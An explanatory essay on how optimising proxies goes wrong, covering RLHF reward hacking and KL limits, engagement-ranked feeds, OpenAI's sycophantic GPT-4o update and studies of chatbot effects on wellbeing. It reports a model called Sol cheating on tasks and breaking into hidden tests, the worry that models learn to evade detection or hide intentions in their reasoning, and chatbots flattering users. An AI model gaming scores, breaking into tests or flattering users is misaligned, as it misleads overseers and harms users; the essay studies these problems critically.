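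Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Someone assessing how dangerous a model is might even count some of the tricks as successes, because breaking into a test takes skill.

METR could define cheating because each task had rules and a correct result. Cheating is harder to define under a wellbeing rubric. Suppose an LLM judge gives higher marks to any reply containing the words "it's your decision", and a chatbot learns to add them to every reply. The chatbot has broken no rule and opened no hidden file, so a reader would have to decide whether the phrase still gives the user any real choice.

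Detected cheating is also a proxy, in this case for misbehaviour as a whole. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because OpenAI and outside testers could catch it. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

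### Staying close to the starting point

The usual safeguard in RLHF is to limit how far training moves the chatbot from its original behaviour, either by capping the KL divergence or by subtracting a penalty for it from the score. The developer doesn't need to know what the score leaves out. If the original chatbot was reasonably warm, a chatbot that still behaves much like it will probably be reasonably warm too.

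Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training early. At a given distance from the original chatbot, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues could use the gold score to decide, but a developer working with a real contested value doesn't have one.

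Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for setting the limit from the amount of data. In their mathematical model, the gain over the original chatbot can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2*p*M))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, *p* the share of possible replies that are relevant to any given prompt, and σ the spread of true values. Raising K beyond the logarithm gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising the limit by only about 2.3. The rule assumes that the comparisons reflect true value, so collecting more of them won't reveal something the labellers never considered.

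A KL limit can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that one reply in a million contains a string to which the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 1,000. Training raises the string's frequency to one in 100 and changes nothing else. The average score rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.08, far less than the 1.4 for picking the best of 10 replies. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy tails a chatbot can reach any average score at a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

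They also searched for strings that would make this trick work on a real reward model. Using the best one they found in 1% of replies would raise the chatbot's average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and future reward models may behave differently.

Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents this failure, but it can also remove important information. If the lowest possible score is −1, a reply that annoys the user may score the same as one that helps her hurt herself.

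Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general case for limiting optimisation. They consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and pursues a fixed reward based on outcomes. Under the conditions they set out, acting at random is safe, because causing a catastrophe takes competence. Full optimisation tends to end in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Their agent is an idealisation, so the proof doesn't establish how close any existing system is to catastrophe. A designer who doesn't know what her reward omits will also struggle to work out how much to limit the agent.

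### More judges and minimum standards

Combining several judges into an *ensemble* is another way to improve the score. In the first example, averaging two judges with independent errors would raise the true value of the top-scoring reply out of 100 from 1.77 to 2.05. Adding more such judges would bring it closer to 2.51, the result with no errors.

The gain shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes. For example, if every judge fails to account for the user's friendships, the ensemble will too. When half the variance of each judge's error is common to all of them, 2.05 is a ceiling, however many judges the developer adds. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state in the title of one that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

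A developer can also set minimum standards rather than adding all the scores into one total. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that when performance is hard to assess, employers use constraints instead of incentives, for instance by limiting what staff may do on company time. Chen and colleagues similarly disqualified any training method that made their model worse at mathematics.

In the example of the recommendation service, suppose the designer requires diversity and wellbeing to stay at 5 or above. The highest score she can then reach is 10, and the true value at that score is 20, the best possible. If she forgets to constrain wellbeing, the optimiser drives it to zero and the true value ends at about 17.2, which is still better than with no constraint.

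Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the agent can't do this kind of damage if it holds everything outside the score fixed, but they admit that this is hard when those things are many and unknown. In their other remedy, the designer scores whatever matters most at the moment, lets the agent make a small improvement, looks at the result, revises the score and repeats. This guarantees progress only if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond.

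Revising the score is probably the best of these remedies for a value that nobody thought to include, since people may notice that value deteriorating. It works less well for harms that appear slowly. If a chatbot's users gradually stopped asking friends for advice, the developer might revise the score many times before anyone noticed.

### Hidden tests and measures kept out of training

Hidden test sets can also reveal overoptimisation. If the developer in the first example gives the winning reply to a new judge, whose errors are independent of the first judge's, the average score drops from 3.55 to 1.77. The difference is the amount that luck added to the original score.

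This works only while the test stays hidden and the developer doesn't use it to choose what to release, such as whichever of 100 versions scores best. Sol's break-ins show that a capable model may find the hidden material itself. New questions written from the same rubric also have the same omissions, so a chatbot that has stopped encouraging people to see their friends could pass every hidden question if none of them concerns friends.

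Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage suggests the more radical option of measuring something and deliberately not rewarding it. OpenAI already does this with its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Training a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning might only teach it to hide them. METR counts this restraint among OpenAI's good safety practices because it reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

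A developer could likewise survey users' wellbeing and never train on the answers. She would give up some improvement where optimisation is harmless. She also could not use the survey to choose between versions of the model, since picking the best of 100 versions optimises for the score just as training does.

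## User ratings and engagement as stand-ins for wellbeing

A wellbeing survey that isn't used in training is slow and expensive, and many users won't answer it. Clicks, time spent, return visits and thumbs-up cost a company almost nothing to collect, because people produce them while using the product. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025), 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in a hundred of them rated one reply a week, the company would get five million ratings a week, many within seconds of the reply, whereas ImpactBench had a panel of 19 outside experts.

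These signals also come from the users themselves. A thumbs-up from the user with the boyfriend reflects her own opinion rather than a rubric designer's opinion about how she should make up her mind. Economists often assume that people's choices show what they want, an idea known as *revealed preference*, and social media companies have built their rankings on it. Twitter's ranking in April 2023, for example, predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

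Users usually give a thumbs-up before they have acted on the reply, and they rate only the reply they got. This weakens the case that a thumbs-up is a safer measure of wellbeing than a click because it records an opinion rather than a choice.

### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person as having two sets of preferences that can conflict. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. The guest's impulsive self takes the next chip because it is there, while the reflective self has a view about how many chips would be enough. The two selves seldom conflict over a bowl of salad, so the host can safely keep refilling it.

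In the model, a user reads posts one at a time. Each post is worth *v* on average to her reflective self until she has had enough, and after each post there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Reading a post costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. There is also a probability *p* that a post hooks her impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next one whether or not she has had enough. If she uses the platform at all, then on average

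posts read = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *p* × *W* ÷ (1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first part covers the posts she wanted to read and the second covers the extra ones she read because she was hooked. If the benefit would be negative, her reflective self foresees this and she stays away.

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so she wants ten posts on average. The table shows what happens as the company makes its posts more compulsive and changes nothing else.

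| Chance that a post hooks her | Posts read | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only *p*, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

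A longer session can also be a good sign. If the company improves its posts so that she wants 12 instead of 10, she reads 12 and her benefit rises from 5 to 6. If it raises *p* to two-thirds instead, she also reads 12, but her benefit falls to 3. The company records a session of 12 posts in both cases.

The same change often makes posts both better and harder to stop reading. If the value of a post in the first example rises by 0.4 × *p*, her benefit grows from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from zero to 0.5, and her sessions grow from ten posts to 11. As *p* rises further, her benefit declines, reaching zero at almost 19 posts per session. A company that followed engagement and stopped at 11 posts would have done her some good, but it could not have learned from session lengths that it should stop there.

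Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so all the harm in their model comes from the company misreading users' behaviour. A company that also sells advertising has a further reason to keep people reading. Under the model, return visits should be a better proxy than session length, since the reflective self decides whether to visit. In practice, though, a notification or a habit can start a visit without much reflection.

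### Points for a row

Facebook tried to replace passive engagement with a measure closer to wellbeing. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over watching videos and scrolling. He expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it.

The company still had to decide what counted as meaningful. The Wall Street Journal described the resulting points system from leaked documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like earned a post one point, a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. A holiday photograph with 100 likes would therefore get 100 points, and a post that provoked 20 people into long arguments would get 600. (Facebook also adjusted the points for how close the people involved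 were.)

Facebook's own researchers warned that angry and misleading posts were doing well under the new system. Staff at a Polish political party told the company that the change had led them to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to about 80% negative. Facebook replied that any ranking can promote harmful posts and that political division is older than social media. The documents are good evidence of what staff and politicians believed, but they can't show how common angry posts would have been under the old ranking.

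Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with its chronological feed, which showed recent tweets from the accounts a user followed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets each person would have seen in each feed. They then showed participants these tweets in random order and asked what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

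The tweets that Twitter's ranking picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents. Readers felt slightly more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that pleasant feelings would bring them back.

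Users wanted to see political tweets from Twitter's ranked feed less than those from the plain feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal trials had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so engagement and stated preference conflicted for political tweets. Across all tweets, though, users slightly preferred the ranked feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a weak proxy for what people said they wanted, and it failed mainly on politics.

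The survey measured reactions to single tweets on one occasion, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues point out that in a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the platforms' ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

### When surveys improved a ranking

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said they wanted to see. The top ten in this simulated feed were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and readers felt happier. But the feed contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and the re-ranking had mainly removed hostility towards the reader's own side, leaving about as much towards opponents as before. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour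 of the less hostile ones. With this second criterion, which users had not chosen, hostility fell a good deal and the feed no longer tilted towards the reader's side.

The New York Times reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020) that Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to predict their answers. In a test on its live feed, the company moved down posts that the model predicted people would call bad. People saw fewer such posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. Because visits fell, the company adopted a weaker version that did not reduce them.

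YouTube has replaced its proxies more than once. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, recounts in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the site ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which rewarded misleading titles. It then switched to watch time and accepted an immediate 20% fall in views. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only for videos rated four or five. Few viewers respond, so YouTube trains a model to predict the others' ratings. This prediction is a proxy for a survey answer, which is itself a proxy for benefit, and it can fail as reward models do when a developer optimises against them.

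### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot company can use ratings more directly than a social network can, because it can train the product to produce what people rate highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company gave user ratings more weight in training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

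A made-up example shows how this can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs ratings make up a fifth of the total, the candid reply wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If they make up two-fifths, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, though only the weighting has changed.

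Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on its standard test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. But the company judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just trained the model on the thumbs ratings. The trial therefore partly measured whether training had raised those ratings.

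OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", were less happy. Some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly warned about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

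OpenAI then trusted the favourable numbers over the unease of a few testers. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

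In its April post, published the day after the withdrawal began, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found that post "relatively thin" but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). OpenAI did not report in either post that it had retrained the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether the sycophancy went away, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

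People who distrust measures and people who want more of them can both cite this episode. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings misled OpenAI twice, first in training and then in the trial. The testers, who had no score, came closer to the truth. But a sycophancy test might have turned their vague unease into a score that managers had to address, if it had checked for more than whether the model abandoned correct answers.

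In May OpenAI promised to start treating behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on proxies or testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### What users rate highly

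The update was one company's mistake and lasted a few days. Two later studies examine whether people generally prefer replies that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Sharma and McCain, two of the four researchers, work for Anthropic. The researchers call an interaction disempowering if it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect the person's own values.

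Nobody can determine a user's values from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for the AI to distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of potential in a conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In one severe pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and the model supplied complete messages with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait.

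Severe potential was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. Anthropic says Claude's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

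Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The result changes when there is evidence that the harm happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and the conversation contained signs that this had gone against their values, such as "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. But users who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings. Most of them went on believing it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

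These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The model that classified the conversations came within one level of human raters over 95% of the time, but this counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, even though only "moderate" would have flagged the conversation. The study's definition of disempowerment also favours one side of an old disagreement about giving advice, since telling the user to leave her boyfriend would count as potentially disempowering and asking her what she values would not. Anthropic points out that laboratories often publish analyses that address their own questions rather than those of outside researchers, and it has begun letting outside institutions run their own studies on its data.

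Thumbs ratings are only one ingredient in training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one up to 32 times, and the preference model chose the best answer. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The preference model therefore did not favour disempowering replies as users' thumbs ratings did, but it did not correct for that bias either.

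An observational study can't show whether agreeable replies change what people do, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people who gave advice on the same personal problems. In one case recounted by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if this was all right. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intentions commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. In the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

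Cheng and colleagues call this *social sycophancy*, because the model affirms the user rather than a statement. The model can do this while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they didn't, it has rejected their stated belief but told them what they hoped to hear.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had secretly told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as neither reasonable nor justified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar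 questions.

This is direct evidence that a developer who selected for ratings or return visits would tend to choose the version that left people less willing to repair a quarrel. But the experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, only one instructed to find fault, so some of the difference in ratings may be ordinary dislike of being told off. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone apologised. And standing firm is the better choice for some people in some quarrels.

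### Who may overrule a rating

The users in these studies said what they liked, and a company that trains its chatbot to do something else is arguably treating adults like children. The user who asked about her boyfriend may have been thinking about him for a year. If she wants a verdict and gives it a thumbs-up, it isn't obvious that OpenAI or a panel of psychiatrists is entitled to decide that the chatbot should have asked her questions instead.

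The research doesn't resolve this complaint. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results may reflect a robust human desire to defer, and that deferring to someone is not bad in itself. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's actual preferences are the ones she holds on reflection. But someone who reads silly posts for an hour after a bad day may not regret it, and when she tells a survey that she would rather have read something serious, she may be saying what she thinks she ought to say. A company can also easily claim to serve users' deeper wishes while pursuing its own interests.

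A thumbs-up is weak evidence that a user consents to being flattered, because she didn't see the alternative reply and may not know that the one she got was flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. A developer can question such a rating without being paternalistic, just as a doctor can question a prescription that her patient likes because nobody mentioned the side effects.

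Training on ratings also affects people who did not give them. When millions of users reward agreement, later users get a more agreeable chatbot even if they don't want one. And when a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the other person involved has an interest in whether the user apologizes but can't rate the response. Protecting that person may or may not be justified, but it isn't paternalism towards the user.

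The charge of paternalism is strongest when a company refuses to give people something they have knowingly asked for. OpenAI's April post offered a partial answer by proposing to let users choose among several default personalities and write their own instructions. A user could then pick a blunt or a gentle chatbot in advance, rather than get one shaped by everyone's average ratings. At least for tone, this respects her choice better than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. It is less suitable for someone who believes that his neighbours are spying on him, since he may well choose a chatbot that agrees.

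### Asking later, or asking for more thought

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It could do this by asking people about a conversation days or weeks afterwards. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that this would catch some failures. People who had sent a message they regretted rated the conversation badly, so a survey after they sent it might well do better than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given before. But people who had adopted a false belief mostly kept it and stayed grateful, so a later survey would probably record them as satisfied.

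Later surveys also miss many of the dissatisfied users, whose answers are needed most. Suppose 1,000 users follow a chatbot's advice, and a month later 700 are glad and 300 are sorry. Of the glad users, 20% answer the survey, but only 5% of the sorry ones do, because most of them have stopped using the app. The company receives 140 good reports and 15 bad ones, and concludes that about 90% of users are happy when the true figure is 70%. It could pay people to answer or follow up with those who have left, but both cost money. A month is also a long wait, given that OpenAI released its update and began withdrawing it within five days.

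A company can instead ask for a more considered rating on the spot. Milli and colleagues did something close to this when they asked people whether they wanted to see similar tweets, and the simulated feed was calmer as a result. For personal advice, reflection alone may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues had people write down their impressions of the chatbot before rating it, and participants still preferred the agreeable chatbot. A rater who has heard only her own side of a quarrel may not discover what is missing, however long she reflects. Showing her two replies together, one of which presents the other person's case, might help more, but a longer and more instructive question also gives its author more influence over the answer.

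### Metrics that can block a launch

Another fix is to keep using ratings but block a release if it does badly on a second measure. For example, a developer might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to choose between two versions only if neither is more sycophantic than the current model. This suits a value that nobody can define precisely, because people who disagree about how much reassurance is ideal may still agree that a sudden increase needs explaining. It would probably have helped in April 2025 if the sycophancy test had covered flattery as well as false statements.

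The veto loses force if a team can keep trying. Say that an update which ought to fail has a one in ten chance of passing through luck. A team that submits ten slightly different versions has a

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of getting at least one of them through. Fresh test cases for each attempt don't prevent this, because every attempt is another draw. The developer would have to limit the number of attempts or demand a better result after each failure.

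It also matters which measure takes priority when measures conflict. When Facebook moved posts that people thought were bad for the world down the feed, it rejected the stronger version of this improvement because it reduced visits. A chatbot company could likewise adopt a sycophancy test and then decline to act on the results whenever doing so meant fewer people came back. OpenAI's May commitment reverses this priority, at least on paper, by letting concerns about a model's behaviour outweigh good A/B test results.

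### Testers who think something is off

Testers can notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's testers did to some extent, and the company concluded that it should have paid closer attention. But they had complained about tone and style, and those complaints are easier to recognize as a warning now than they were before the launch. The published accounts don't show how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If testers object to every second release, always following their objections would block many harmless changes.

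OpenAI's testers are experienced model designers who have absorbed the company's rules for how its models should behave. This helps them notice when a model breaks the rules, but not when the rules are flawed. Psychiatrists with a shared rubric could not agree on the best reply to a person in distress, so there is little reason to expect a few employees to represent everyone who asks ChatGPT about a relationship. Giving volunteers early access would widen the group, though people who volunteer to try a new chatbot probably like chatbots more than most people do.

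A company could make these judgements more useful by asking testers before each launch to write down what they expect to go wrong, then comparing their notes with what users report. Over several releases, it would learn which testers' concerns to take seriously. It could also turn a recurring complaint into a test, as OpenAI said it would do with sycophancy.

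## Checking a wellbeing score against effects on people

Benchmarks, thumbs ratings and testers' unease are all based on what a chatbot writes. A developer who concludes from them that users are better off is assuming that replies that look good also benefit users. Heart specialists made a similar assumption in the 1980s, when they gave patients drugs that improved an easily measured proxy. They had a convincing explanation of why the proxy mattered, but the drugs killed some patients.

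### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

A heart attack often damages the heart muscle and leaves it prone to extra beats, which come before the chamber has filled with blood. These beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes the reasoning at the time that suppressing extra beats should therefore prevent sudden deaths. A day-long heartbeat recording could show whether a drug suppressed them, whereas counting deaths would take a large trial lasting several years.

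One small trial might have served as a warning. Cowley and colleagues gave a drug called lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. In the sixth week, they found severely irregular heartbeats in two of the 24 lorcainide patients whose heartbeats they could still record, and in 13 of 34 on the placebo. But nine patients on lorcainide had died by then, compared with one on the placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts that the researchers said the drug worked against irregular heartbeats and that they had not designed the study to test survival. They ran the trial in 1980 but did not publish it until 1993, when they presented it as an example of publication bias.

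The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, did test the drugs' effect on survival. Its main comparison involved 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and admitted only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned patients to keep taking a drug (flecainide or encainide) or switch to a placebo.

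The organisers stopped both drugs in 1989. In their full report in 1991, they counted 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on the placebo (3.5%), over ten months on average. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that the trial continued with a third drug, which the organisers abandoned in 1992 after more deaths. Someone who looked only at the heart recordings would have counted the drugs as a success in every patient who entered the trial.

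### When a proxy can replace an outcome

Medical researchers call a quickly measured quantity a *surrogate endpoint* when they use it in a trial in place of a slow or rare outcome. A correlation with the outcome isn't enough to justify this, since patients with more extra beats really did die more often. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition in 1989. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture everything the treatment does to the outcome:

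P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

If you know a patient's reading on the surrogate, learning which treatment she had should not change your estimate of her chances. Flecainide violated this condition because it suppressed extra heartbeats but could also cause fatal heart rhythms.

A chatbot could break it too. Suppose a developer trains a model to show more empathy, and its benchmark score rises by 10 points. In earlier data each point went with a fall of 0.02 in users' loneliness on a four-point scale, so she expects a fall of 0.2. But the training also makes the chatbot such good company that some users cancel evenings with friends, which raises average loneliness by 0.3. The net effect is

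−0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1

and users end up lonelier, even though the score went up and its old link with loneliness was real.

It is very hard to prove that a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so researchers also look across many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate this way, because trials of several kinds of drug showed that lowering it prevented strokes.

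Even good evidence may not apply to people unlike those studied. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with other heart conditions. A wellbeing score that worked for adults with career worries might likewise fail for lonely teenagers.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of what happens to chatbot users over weeks. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks, during which the participants exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal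 or open-ended).

OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the four outcomes, which the researchers had registered in advance.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 |
| Socialising with other people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use of chatbots | PCUS | 1 to 5 |

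In the first version of the results, from March 2025, participants were less lonely on average by the end, especially after using the engaging voice. The assigned conditions had no significant effects in the version revised that October. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so even a clear fall in average loneliness could have come from the season or from taking part in a study.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, and this got a lot of press coverage. This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned them to use it more. In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues argue that lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more. They also note that participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average and the effects were small.

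Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which deals with more of this problem than Ophir and colleagues acknowledge. But the adjustment can't account for events during the month. If a participant's boyfriend leaves her in the second week, she may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, without either causing the other. In a week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by contrast, people who sent more messages had a larger fall in loneliness. Ophir and colleagues themselves caution that weak evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

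### Warmer chatbots and more flattering ones

Researchers have to vary a chatbot's behaviour themselves to learn what it does to people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to a model's internal calculations to adjust how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. At the highest setting the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the lowest it was cold and formal.

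Researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was four points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future.

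After a month, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any average effect is probably small. The estimate for social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). The warmer versions did lift users' mood briefly, so a developer who had tested mood right after each chat would have reached a more favorable conclusion.

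The topic mattered slightly more than the warmth. People assigned to talk about their emotions ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but replaced something more useful. Their evidence is a comparison with a separate group of people who had only one conversation, but they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

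Flattery has a clearer link to a later effect on users. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a fourth group had no AI. By the end, users of the affirming version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They didn't spend less time with other people.

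The likely reason is that people compared the chatbot with their friends. Those who used the affirming version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the difference of 0.19 points is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on the result.

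### Advice that people followed

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested advice more directly. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but they were no better off in the long run than those who had talked about hobbies.

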